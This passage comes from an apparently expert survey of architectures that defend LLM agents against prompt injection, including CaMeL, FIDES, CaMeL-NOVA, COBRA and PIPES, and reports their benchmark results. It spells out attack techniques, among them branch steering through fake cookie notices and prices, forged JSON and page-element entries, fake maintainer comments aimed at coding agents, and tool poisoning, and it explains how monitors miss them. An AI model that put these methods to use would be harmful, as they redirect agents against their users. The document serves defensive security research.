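The tools $f_1, \ldots, f_n$ and their order are the same for every $u$, but the values $x_i$ depend on $u$. An attacker can also cut the sequence short by planting an address that fails the policy check, which stops the email and keeps Bob from getting his document.

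In a program with branches, $u$ can affect which path the agent takes, but it can't add a path that the planner didn't write. Peters-Gill and colleagues define this as control-flow integrity, meaning that execution stays within a plan determined by trusted information. Data-flow integrity would also stop $u$ from choosing the branch or setting security-critical values, but it depends on further restrictions. The distinction matters more for graphical interfaces, where *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planner write loops and branches in advance for screens it hasn't seen. FIDES has no complete, fixed program. Its guarantee applies to each call separately, and it weakens wherever a policy accepts an untrusted value of a narrow type.

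Tool calls fixed before an agent reads untrusted data can still do harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that has to email today's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can rewrite the email. The paper also considers a file assistant that commits in advance to two harmless-looking commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An attacker who controls the arguments can use these commands to move sensitive files to a public network drive.

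Text shown to the user is just as exposed to attack. The planner can display a summary of untrusted data without processing its contents, so the attacker's words can appear under the assistant's name. Willison imagines a summary that tells the user to paste scrambled text into a website to get a picture of a monkey. The scrambled text encodes the user's private data. By default, FIDES treats replies to the user as inconsequential and doesn't check them.

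Secrets can leak through the quarantined model as well. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs about which small example agents leak and which don't. In Dongol's model of the dual-model pattern, an injection can only corrupt an answer, but the corrupted answer may depend on everything in the query. If an agent gives the quarantined model a private file and a stranger's email and asks it to draft a reply, the reply may contain the file, perhaps in invisible characters.

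An agent can reveal a secret through its actions without ever copying it. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which covers direct copying but not inferences from the agent's choice of calls. If an agent writes to a supplier only when a confidential budget allows the purchase, the message reveals something about the budget without quoting it. They chose explicit secrecy over full noninterference, a stronger property that would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something private.

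Timing can also leak secrets. In another of Dongol's examples, which uses a single model with a monitor, Alice approves the exact wording of one reply. A planted instruction makes the model try to send a private value immediately. The monitor blocks this unless the value matches the approved reply, in which case the reply goes out one step early. Only an observer who can time the messages as well as read them learns whether the private value matches.

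All of this assumes that outside text does not reach the planner, which is harder to ensure when agents delegate to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, all running GPT-5.2, and asked them to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applicants. A planted instruction in the applicant database stayed inside variables until the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as its user's words and followed the planted instruction. The agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outside address, even though each agent had followed a plan made from input it treated as trusted.

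The proposed remedy is to send untrusted values between agents through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read. On a multi-agent extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channel. The 0.2% is an average over the benchmark's attacks, and an attacker who knows about the weak handover between agents could succeed much more often. The remedy makes the agents somewhat less useful, though the loss is smaller with stronger models.

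### When the instructions are in the data

All these designs have trouble when users want an agent to act on what it reads. If a user says "do what this email asks" or "install the program by following its instructions", a planner that can't see the text can't plan the work. Costa and colleagues classify only 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as depending on data in this way, but 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. Many of FIDES's failures in banking were intended refusals, because the task was to read a file and carry out its instructions.

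Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, address this by letting the planner take instructions from outside text, but only if the user approves. Their system also hides outside text behind identifiers and sends questions about it to a model with few or no privileges. When the planner asks to use a piece of text as an instruction, the system first shows the user the text and its source. For an installation guide from a fake repository, the user would see the commands and the web address before anything ran. The system also warns the user when untrusted data is about to enter a sensitive call or the final answer, which covers the case of the monkey picture.

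On a version of AgentDojo with added attacks that supply false information instead of orders, this defence raised the share of tasks completed without a successful attack from 28% to 56%, across four models from 2024. Attacks succeeded on 39% to 81% of tasks for the ordinary agent, depending on the model, and on none with the defence. Kim and colleagues count an attack as failed whenever the user gets a warning, so the result doesn't show whether users heed the warnings. The system raised about 1.5 warnings per task, against 4.1 for an agent that asks before every call. It also took 63% longer and used 91% more tokens.

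Beurer-Kellner and colleagues respond by recommending agents built for particular applications, because they doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably secure with current kinds of language model. The designer of a specialized agent can work out which decisions need outside text. An email assistant rarely needs such text to choose its actions. To tell regular collaborators about a holiday, it needs a plan that can handle an unknown number of recipients, but it doesn't need to read a stranger's email to decide what to do. A coding agent is more limited without outside text. In their safest design, it sees unfamiliar code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, perhaps with names of at most 30 characters, and loses the explanations and examples that a programmer would want.

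The refund agent suits this approach because the shop knows every action it might need before any email arrives. The quarantined model could answer one question, such as whether the customer reports damage. A dishonest customer can get a false yes by planting an instruction or by lying about the kettle. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same point about an agent that collects invoices. A malicious file can cause the model to misclassify it as an invoice, but the attacker could have sent a fake invoice anyway.

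The objection is therefore partly right. Kim and colleagues examined 108 failed tasks, and about three quarters failed because the planner mishandled the identifiers or asked poor questions. Newer models should fix many of these failures. A better planner will not help, however, when the user has asked the agent to obey a document. The user has then chosen to give the document's author some control over the agent's actions, and the design can only limit that control or ask the user to confirm it.

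### Separation in products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES to outside developers in May as part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, FIDES automatically spreads labels through tool calls and applies policies before a sensitive tool runs. Developers still have to decide which sources to label as trusted.

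Google's Chrome uses a looser form of separation. The browser agent's main planning model reads web pages, and Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls it "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection for that reason. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal and can veto it. The critic sees only metadata about the action, not raw page content. Parker credits the dual-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations, and Google Cloud lists the critic among the protections for Chrome's auto browse feature.

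Under this arrangement, a malicious page can still influence what the planner proposes, and the attack succeeds if the critic finds the proposal consistent with the user's goal. For example, the page might steer an agent shopping for a T-shirt to an overpriced one. Parker claims only that the web can't poison the critic directly. The word "directly" is needed because the critic judges proposals from a model that has read the page.

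Chrome adds limits that don't depend on the critic's assessment of a single action. A separate gating function, also shielded from page content, decides which websites are relevant to the task. The full design separates sites the agent may only read from sites where it may also click and type, though the first version tracked only the second group. The agent must also get the user's confirmation before visiting banking or medical sites, and is meant to pause before buying something or sending a message.

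## Computer-use agents steered among approved branches

In Chrome, as in most computer-use agents, the planner reads the pages it acts on. These agents operate a graphical interface by clicking and typing, and a model chooses each action from a new screenshot. Adverts, product reviews and strangers' comments therefore reach the model that chooses the actions. A designer who wants to prevent this has to stop the planner from seeing the screen.

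Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built such an agent, CaMeL-NOVA, in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. CaMeL-NOVA adapts CaMeL, whose planner writes a complete program before any part of the system reads outside data.

### Writing the branches in advance

CaMeL's planner could handle Bob's document in five lines because every tool did one known thing. A planner that can't see the screen can predict much less about a computer-use task. If the user wants this month's weather forecast for Manchester, the correct click depends on whether a browser is already open, which page it is showing, and whether a cookie notice is covering the search box. The planner never sees any of this, so it has to write a branch for every case it can foresee.

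CaMeL-NOVA's planner builds these branches from three steps:

- Observe: a quarantined model looks at the screen, or at the browser's list of page elements, and describes what is there.
- Verify: another quarantined call compares the description with a condition the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
- Act: the interpreter takes the branch for that verdict. If the branch needs a click, a quarantined model finds the element and returns its coordinates.

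One published plan handles the request "browse the natural products database". It first checks whether the screen shows a website, an empty browser tab or the desktop. If there is a cookie notice, it then tries four descriptions of the accept button. On a website, it uses the site's search box and turns to a general web search only if the results look irrelevant. On the desktop, it looks for a browser icon and, if it finds none, opens the browser from the system menu.

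The plans are far more complicated than those CaMeL writes for text tools. The comparison below sets AgentDojo beside OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP:

| Average per plan | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL-NOVA on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's answer | 1.9 | 24.2 |

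The last row matters most for security. Outside content can influence the program's path at about two points with text tools and about 24 on a screen, though in any given run, roughly half of a plan's steps are unused fallbacks.

The agent needs these branches. Given up to three attempts at each of 60 tasks, an earlier version without the three-step method solved 11, and CaMeL-NOVA solved 35. Planning without seeing the screen still lowers performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, free to look at the screen but limited to 15 steps, had solved 109 OSWorld tasks. On those tasks, CaMeL-NOVA, with Claude reading the screen for it, completed 28.4% on the first attempt and 56.9% within five. The paper's headline claim that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance comes from the higher figure. The comparison is a little unfair to CaMeL-NOVA because it includes only tasks Claude had already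 solved, and Claude would probably have missed some of them on a second run.

Foerster and colleagues report an improvement of up to 19% with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, but they compare three attempts by CaMeL-NOVA with one by the ordinary agent. On a single attempt, the ordinary agent solved 60 of 339 tasks and CaMeL-NOVA solved 51. Counting the best of several attempts also assumes that something can recognise the successful one and that the task is safe to repeat, which buying a train ticket is not.

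FIDES, which plans one step at a time, can use the same method. It solved 40 of the 60 tasks within five attempts, and CaMeL-NOVA solved 39. But FIDES used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL-NOVA. The FIDES planner also had to receive the verdicts, so the researchers capped how often it could reuse any one variable.

### Choosing a branch for the agent

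Like CaMeL, CaMeL-NOVA has control-flow integrity, so instructions on a web page to email the user's passwords have no effect. But an attacker can still exploit steps already in the plan. In branch steering, false screen content makes the agent take a harmful branch that the planner wrote for a different situation.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coffee maker if the total is at most $50 and otherwise add it to a wish list. The planner writes both branches and has the quarantined model read the total. The true total is $80, but the seller has put a fake order summary showing $40 in the product description. The model reports $40, and the agent buys the coffee maker. The fake summary contains no instruction, the user asked for both actions, and the program compared the numbers correctly.

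With a program that branches, the calls the agent makes become

$$f_{b(u),1}(x_1(u)),\; f_{b(u),2}(x_2(u)),\; \ldots$$

where $b(u)$ is the branch that the untrusted content $u$ selects. Only data-flow integrity would make $b$, and every security-critical value $x_i$, independent of $u$.

For text tools, CaMeL can get close to this with its tags. In its strictest setting, an action inherits the tags of the data that selected its branch, so a policy can block it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks using false data succeeded 25.0% of the time against CaMeL without this tracking and never against the strictest setting. The tracking is less useful for screens, because nearly every action in a CaMeL-NOVA plan follows a look at the screen and would therefore count as untrusted. A policy would also have to evaluate actions such as "click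 at (412, 230)", which may open a tab on one page and confirm a bank transfer on another.

Foerster and colleagues therefore left policies out and tested whether a second source of information could catch false answers. One check compares the quarantined model's answer with the page structure, the browser's list of the elements on the page. The other uses a second model, from a different company, to judge whether the answer fits the screenshot.

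### The false cookie notice

European websites commonly open with a cookie notice, so almost every browsing plan includes a step for dismissing one. In the first attack, an advert imitates such a notice. The program queries the quarantined model for the position of the button that accepts cookies, the model returns the position of the fake button, and the agent clicks it, which opens the attacker's site. The planner can't predict which page will be showing when the step runs, so it can't specify where a genuine notice would be. An attacker can also put the advert on a page that the agent is likely to visit later in the task.

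The page-structure check works against simple adverts, which consist of an image and a link. The advertising network puts these inside a frame labelled "Advertisement", so the checker can detect that the agent is about to click on an advert. But some adverts contain their own page code, and for these the browser lists a cookie notice instead of the label. The attacker has then influenced both the answer being checked and the list it is compared with, because the advertiser can write to the page structure that had served as a trusted channel.

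A person can see that the notice sits inside a banner, but the second model has a harder task because a model told to look for fakes also flags genuine notices. In ten runs of each attack, the page-structure check flagged six of the simple adverts, and the version with the second model flagged five of the adverts with their own code. On 17 ordinary tasks, the page-structure check raised four false alarms and the version with the second model raised three. All but one of these came from a genuine cookie notice. The samples are too small for precise rates, but catching about half the attacks does not justify interrupting about a fifth of ordinary tasks.

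Some attacks failed for a more encouraging reason. The plan specified a button, and a simple advert can't contain a real one. Writing narrower questions into the plan therefore gives attackers fewer ways to supply false answers.

### The altered image

The second attack changes the pixels of an advert but not the page's structure. On a medical website, the program prompted UI-TARS to find the link to the natural products database. With the altered advert on the screen, the model returned the position of a link to a specific drug, with the explanation that the drug is classed as a natural product.

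The second model failed to catch this attack because the image had to deceive only the first model. The second model was checking whether the answer was plausible, and the attackers had tuned the image to produce a plausible answer. It was given an ordinary page, a genuine link and a sensible explanation, with nothing odd except some noise in a banner. Foerster and colleagues had reason to hope that a second model would catch the attack, because an image tuned to deceive one model often fails to deceive another. A check that finds the link independently and compares positions might have done better.

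The researchers used UI-TARS's internals to compute the image and demonstrated it on one page with one target. An advertiser could still profit from it, for example a drug company that wants agents to visit its product page.

### How much harm a blind planner leaves

The difficulty of an attack depends on what the user has asked for. An attacker can divert the agent to another site, or send it down a dead end, with one false answer to a routine question. To steal money, the attacker needs a plan that already includes a payment, a user who is logged in at that moment, and at least two false answers that agree, such as one for the recipient's field and one for the confirm button. To steal data, the attacker needs a plan that includes both reading something private and sending something, and has to falsify both steps.

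Blind planning thus puts many actions out of reach, but it protects less on a screen than with text tools. When CaMeL's planner writes `send_email`, the agent can only send an email. When CaMeL-NOVA's planner writes "click the button that accepts cookies", the plan fixes only the click, and an attacker may be able to decide what that click does.

### Checking the request instead of the click

*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found it better to check the requests an agent's browser sends to websites than to restrict the agent's clicks. Restricting clicks works badly because an agent can reach the same result in many ways. When one agent was blocked from opening the site Hacker News directly, it went through a search engine instead. But any click that changes something on a website makes the browser send the site a request, and that request specifies the operation, such as placing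 an order or adding a login key to an account.

ceLLMate is a browser extension that intercepts these requests. It relies on a site description, in which the site's operator lists the requests that matter and what each one does. A language model picks the rules that fit the user's task from a ready-made set, the user confirms them, and the extension enforces them for the whole session. Under the rule "orders of at most $50", the extension reads the total from a page element that the site description names, so a false total elsewhere on the page has no effect.

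This prevents a false screen from giving the agent a permission that the session lacks. Meng and colleagues say that it also blocks branch steering, but they acknowledge elsewhere that their system can't prevent the misuse of permitted actions. For example, suppose the user wants the coffee maker only if its average rating is above four stars. A false rating can still trigger a purchase under $50, because the session permits such purchases.

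### COBRA

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRA, a system that combines a modified version of ceLLMate's checks with a blind planner. COBRA attaches limits to each branch of the plan instead of to the session. It also covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that websites and other services use to offer tools to agents.

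For the coffee maker, COBRA would work roughly like this:

1. It gives the planner the user's request and the descriptions of sites and tools that the user has approved. The planner writes the branching program.
2. If the task needs a security-critical value that nobody has supplied, such as the account number for a payment, COBRA asks the user before anything runs. Nothing on a web page can trigger such a question later.
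3. Ordinary code lists the branches and the variable that each condition tests. The planner then attaches limits to each branch. The buying branch may place an order at this shop with a price of at most $50, and the other branch may only add to the wish list.
4. The quarantined model reads the total. It has to return a number or report that it can't see one, and ordinary code then evaluates the condition.
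5. A component called the Branch Resolution Hub activates the limits of the chosen branch, on top of those of any branch that contains it. When the branch ends, its permissions end too.
6. Two proxies, programs that sit between the agent and the outside world, check every web request and every MCP call against the active limits.

Now the seller's box leads the model to report $40. The agent enters the buying branch and clicks the order button, but the browser's request contains a price of $80, so the proxy blocks it. The user doesn't get a wish-list entry but isn't charged.

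COBRA therefore falls short of data-flow integrity even as Zingrillo and colleagues define it, because the false total determined which branch the agent took. COBRA does limit what the agent can do on that branch. In Askarov and Myers's terms, the plan endorses the untrusted number, provided the resulting request passes a check.

The check fails if the request doesn't contain the price. Many shops' order requests contain only item numbers, and the shop works out the total. COBRA then has only the figure on the screen, and the quarantined model can't reliably tell the shop's total from a similar figure in an advert or a review. ceLLMate's named page element avoids this problem if the shop is willing to provide one, although the figure may be out of date when the order is sent.

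The descriptions are a trusted channel too, so COBRA has to protect them. When a user approves one, COBRA stores its hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. If a site or tool later substitutes a different description, COBRA won't use it until the user approves it. COBRA also checks that each call goes to the approved server, so another server can't substitute a tool with the same name. Matching hashes show only that a description hasn't changed since the user approved it, so they don't protect against one that was misleading from the start.

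The language model that writes the limits sees only trusted input, so no attacker can influence them, but the model can still make them too loose. Meng and colleagues found that three leading models of 2025 picked the right set of ready-made rules for at least 94% of tasks, and some of the errors granted more than the task needed. They consider it substantially harder to write rules from scratch, which is closer to what COBRA's planner does.

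### STEER-Bench

To test COBRA, Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench, with 101 tasks ranging from bank transfers to changes in a patient's drug dose. Some tasks appear with several attacks, so the benchmark has 199 cases with an attack and 138 without. The attacks include changing a value in an otherwise proper request, sending a request to the wrong site, and moving a forbidden operation from the web page to a tool call.

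| Agent | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Standard agent (UI-TARS) | 94.4% |
| Dual-model baseline (GPT-5 plans, UI-TARS reads the screen) | 89.5% |
| COBRA with the protection under test switched off | 87.6% |
| COBRA | 0% |

The first two agents could run only 74 of the 199 attack cases, because the other 125 involve tool calls or approved descriptions. Their averages weight each group of attacks by its full size in the benchmark.

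The third row shows that the attacks work without COBRA's protections, so the 0% isn't due to weak attacks. But the scoring favours COBRA. An attack counts as successful when the harmful action violates the constraints in force at that moment, which are the constraints COBRA exists to enforce. The 0% is therefore good evidence that the enforcement works, but little evidence about harm that stays within the constraints, such as the purchase triggered by a false rating. Also, although the attackers knew how COBRA works, they couldn't see the plan or adapt to it.

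One group of nine attacks tried to make the agent do something outside its plan. They succeeded 89% of the time against the dual-model baseline, which is supposed to make this impossible. This is probably because the baseline enforces control-flow integrity only over the sequence of clicks, while STEER-Bench checks the request each click produces, so a planned click can still trigger an unplanned operation.

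In the cases without attacks, COBRA kept 97% of the dual-model baseline's task completion. It blocked a legitimate action in four of these 138 cases, all in tasks that test how permissions expire or accumulate from branch to branch. The loss in task completion is much larger when COBRA is compared with an unrestricted agent.

### 1,312 attacks from other benchmarks

Zingrillo and colleagues also ran COBRA on attacks that other people had designed, taken from four benchmarks. They report that 1,259 of the 1,312 attacks fell within COBRA's threat model and that it blocked all of those. The benchmarks include WASP and OS-Harm, which plants instructions in desktop tasks.

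The other two concern MCP. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. An agent reads the descriptions before it starts work, so the poisoned tool never has to run. Its description might tell the agent that all emails must go to a certain address "for secure routing", and the agent then misuses a legitimate email tool. *MCPSecBench* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 kinds of attack across all parts of an MCP system, including the network connection and the software that hosts the agent.

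The paper doesn't itemise the 53 attacks it leaves out, but its figures for each benchmark add up exactly:

| Benchmark | Attacks | In scope | Left out | What the omitted attacks do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | 51 | 21 | 30 | Use channels the web proxy doesn't inspect, such as email protocols |
| WASP | 21 | 19 | 2 | Depend on the meaning of free text |
| MCPTox | 1,223 | 1,210 | 13 | Have a hidden effect on the server |
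| MCPSecBench | 17 | 9 | 8 | Mostly target the host, the connection or software bugs |
| Total | 1,312 | 1,259 | 53 | |

The 30 omitted OS-Harm attacks failed anyway, because the plan contained no step that would carry them out. With those included, COBRA stopped 1,289 of the 1,312 attacks. The other 23 are attacks that it can't stop or that the researchers didn't test. The eight from MCPSecBench may include tool poisoning, which the researchers tested through MCPTox instead.

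MCPTox supplies 96% of the attacks in scope, so the total is mainly evidence that COBRA can recognise a tool call that the plan doesn't allow. It is almost no evidence about attacks through screens. The 100% attack success rate given for MCPTox without enforcement applies to an agent that always obeys the poisoned description. Wang and colleagues measured an average success rate of 36.5% across 20 agent set-ups, all with models from 2025 or earlier.

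Only 40 of the attacks in scope involve web requests, but these are more informative. For the 21 from OS-Harm, the researchers used an agent instructed to obey whatever it read on the screen, so only the proxy could stop the attacks. All 21 unauthorised requests went through without the proxy, and none did with it.

COBRA blocked all 19 attacks from WASP when it had approved site descriptions, but only five without them. In that case, it can check only whether the plan may contact a site. It therefore blocked the five attacks that sent data to another site, but all 14 that misused the site the user was already on succeeded. In one of these, the user wanted to comment on a GitLab issue, and the attack created a deploy key, which gives its holder access to the project's code. Both requests go to GitLab, so COBRA could not tell them apart without the description.

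Websites rarely publish such descriptions, so on most sites an attacker could still use the 14 same-site attacks. Zingrillo and colleagues offer a tool, MESA, that explores a site and drafts a description for its owner to correct. Its drafts covered everything needed for 18 of 26 Reddit tasks and 18 of 25 tasks on other websites. A careful reviewer still needs to check the drafts, since COBRA can't restrict a field that the description omits. Site owners may also not want to help, especially if they earn money from advertising to human visitors.

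Better descriptions wouldn't help with attacks that depend on meaning. Posting two comments to the same page can produce requests that differ only in their text, and one comment may be abusive. In the 13 hidden-effect cases from MCPTox, the honest and malicious tools receive the same call, and only what the server does with it differs. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* describes a similar gap for agents without a screen, where a research paper can bias a reviewing agent into praising it without the agent making any unauthorised call.

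### The cost in completed tasks

Zingrillo and colleagues measured completion on 361 tasks from a version of OSWorld that includes MCP tools. Each agent had up to five attempts:

| Model reading the screen | Unrestricted agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 23.5% | 36.8%, with GPT-5 as planner |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | 25.5%, with Kimi K2.5 as planner |
| Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | 38.8%, with Sonnet 5 as planner |

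The improvement in the first row comes from adding a much stronger model as planner. When the same model does both jobs, COBRA completes 12 to 17 percentage points fewer tasks than the unrestricted agent. The difference varies by application. With Sonnet 5, COBRA completed 14 of 47 spreadsheet tasks and the unrestricted agent completed 35, but in the code editor VS Code, COBRA completed 18 of 23 and the unrestricted agent 14. In a spreadsheet, the next step often depends on what the cells contain, which the planner cannot see and has to guess.

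COBRA seems to have improved on CaMeL-NOVA. With the same two models, it completed 41.9% of 86 tasks that both teams used, compared with 25.6% for the earlier system. MCP may account for part of the difference, since tool descriptions show the planner what it can do and sometimes let the agent avoid the screen.

Part of the remaining gap comes from branches the planner failed to foresee. COBRA can reduce this by having the planner write five plans, each with a different approach, and merging them into one program before anything runs. This raised the number of tasks completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105 of 361 and cost $0.59 per task, compared with $0.33 for ordinary planning with retries. Merging the plans also adds branches, and an attacker can try to select any new branch that depends on the screen, so the limits on each branch matter more.

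Stronger planners should narrow the gap further. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested ordinary CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks with text tools. Blind planning lowered performance by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Screens are harder to predict than text tools, and nobody has yet published the same comparison on screens with models that strong. Zingrillo and colleagues suggest training planners on records of real computer use, so they learn which notices, failed clicks and page layouts to expect.

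## Untrusted text taken for trusted records

A planner that never sees a screen or an email still acts on values that another model extracts for it. That model usually gets trusted and untrusted values together. For example, an email tool returns the sender's address, which the mail service fills in, along with a message that a stranger wrote. An attacker can't change the address, but can format the message so that the model mistakes part of it for another email from a different sender. An attacker can also use their own field to make a claim that should come only from someone else's field, as when a restaurant states its own customer rating.

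### One email read as two

Tools often return results in JSON, a text format that uses quotation marks, colons and braces to show where each field and item begins and ends. An email in JSON might have four fields. The mail service supplies the identifier and the sender, while whoever wrote the email controls the subject and the body.

Suppose an attacker sends an email whose body looks like the end of one email followed by the start of another from Alice. A parser, which splits JSON into fields, finds one email from the attacker, but a language model may find two, the second from Alice. If it does, and the user has asked the agent to deal with Alice's requests, the agent treats the attacker's request as hers. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* calls this attack agent data injection.

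The paper contrasts it with ordinary instruction injection. Let $I$ be the agent's instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the untrusted data and $D_A$ the attacker's text, and let $\|$ mean that one text is embedded in another. The attacker can write only to the untrusted part, so the model's input has the same form in both attacks. If an instruction injection works, the model behaves almost as if the text had been part of its instructions:

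$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U)).$$

If an agent data injection works, the model behaves almost as if the text had been part of the trusted data:

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U)).$$

Training a model to respect message roles strengthens the boundary between $I$ and the data, but does little for the boundary between the sender and the body within the data, because both arrive in the same tool message. The agent also keeps working on the user's task, so a monitor that checks for departures from the task will not detect any.

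SQL injection is a related attack, in which someone types a quotation mark into a web form and the database reads what follows as a command. Web developers usually prevent it by escaping the quotation mark, which means adding a backslash so that the parser treats it as ordinary text. Escaping works because a parser follows exact rules, but a model infers the structure and will often accept punctuation that no parser would. With GPT-5.2, fake JSON entries built with escaped quotation marks succeeded 41.8% of the time. The rate was 43.3% when curly quotation marks were used instead, and 38.8% with dollar signs.

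The researchers tested six models on simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar contains. An attack succeeded if the model's answer used the attacker's data:

| Model | Fake entries in JSON | Fake buttons in web-page data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
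| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Web agents don't escape punctuation, so an attacker can use the genuine characters. This probably explains some of the higher rates in the last column. All six models date from 2025, and the rates may not hold for current models.

### Attacks on working agents

An agent that reads a web page usually gets a numbered list of the page's elements and clicks an element by giving its number. The agent's software keeps a private table that matches the numbers to the real elements. On a test shopping site, researchers posted a product review containing a fake list entry for a "Read More" button, with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When a user asked for a summary of the reviews, the model returned the number listed for "Read More", and the software clicked "Buy Now". This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity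 and the open-source Nanobrowser, which all number elements in order, so an attacker can predict the numbers. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives each element a random identifier.

The attacks on coding agents worked against Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In one attack, a developer asks the agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in a GitHub discussion. The agents generally refuse to run commands from unknown commenters. But if a stranger posts a comment containing a fake second comment that appears to be from a maintainer, the agent proposes to run the stranger's command.

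In another attack, a stranger submits a malicious code change with a description that imitates the agent's own record of fetching and displaying the code. The fake record shows a harmless change, so the agent concludes that it has already seen the code and moves to merge the real change without looking at it.

Most of these agents ask for approval before acting, but this offers limited protection. Claude in Chrome's prompt named the website but not the button the agent would click. Claude Code's prompt described the attacker's package as one "suggested by maintainer", repeating the forgery in the agent's own words to the person approving it. A developer who checked the discussion on GitHub would have noticed the forgery, but the agent would then have saved them little work.

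The attacker has to know how the agent lays out its data. Anyone can find the layout in software that runs on their own computer. When the layout existed only on a company's servers, the researchers had to get the model to output it. Woohyuk Choi, one of the researchers, told The Hacker News in July 2026 that this had worked, with varying effort, on GPT, Claude and Gemini.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed to the researchers that the attack is valid. Choi said the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned", and Nanobrowser had not replied. The Hacker News knew of no use of the attack outside research.

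### Which defences helped

The researchers also added 108 agent data injections to AgentDojo and ran them against GPT-5.2 with a range of defences:

| Defence | What it does | Successful data injections |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A model checks actions against the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans first, then has separate agents carry out the steps | 40.7% |
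| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable suffix to each field's name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policies | Keeps untrusted data away from the planner | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks the origin of each value | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls with written policies | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks which data selected each branch | 0% |

AgentDojo's 935 instruction injections succeeded between 0.0% and 0.7% of the time in these set-ups. Those attacks don't adapt to the defences, so the low rates make the defences look somewhat stronger than they are. The contrast still shows that resistance to instruction injections gives little protection against data injections. Prompt Guard detected 326 of the instruction injections and none of the data injections. AlignmentCheck flagged 14 of the 108 data injections for a person to review, but gave the right reason for only one.

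CaMeL's quarantined model returned wrong values from the false entries. The normal version blocked fewer of the resulting calls than it should have, because a bug removed the origin tags when the quarantined model extracted a value. The strict version completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent.

Random field names reduce task completion much less, to 83.3%. They work where the attacker has to imitate a particular field, such as the sender. On the simple JSON questions, they cut the attack's success rate to 3% or less. But when the agent adds up an account history, it can still count a fake transaction, even if the entry has the wrong field names. On web pages, the defence depends entirely on keeping the identifier secret. An attacker who guessed it succeeded 60% to 100% of the time.

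Stripping suspicious punctuation from untrusted fields also stopped nearly all the JSON attacks. But links and file paths contain the same characters, and the models' accuracy on ordinary JSON questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

### A restaurant that announces its own rating

Even a model that reads every boundary correctly can give a field too much weight. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants mild rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The delivery platform rates Honest Bowl 4.5 and Attacker Noodles 3.9. Restaurants write their own tags, which should describe the food. Attacker Noodles uses its tags to claim a platform rating of 4.9, and the agent orders from it.

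An outright command in the tags would have been easier to stop. In the same example, a guardrail that reviews the agent's actions blocks the order when the tags tell the agent to ignore other restaurants, but approves it when they contain the false rating, because ordering from a restaurant rated 4.9 is what the user wanted.

Kariyappa and colleagues call this state corruption because it corrupts the agent's picture of its surroundings. The restaurant has no authority over platform ratings, so its claim would be out of place even if the number were correct. A defence can therefore reject the claim without finding out the true rating.

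Their system, PIPES, screens each tool result before the agent reads it. It checks that each field contains the kind of content it should, so a restaurant tag may describe a dish but not report a rating. It also ranks the sources and flags content that contradicts a higher-ranking source. It doesn't flag content just because its source ranks low, since most restaurant tags are harmless and useful.

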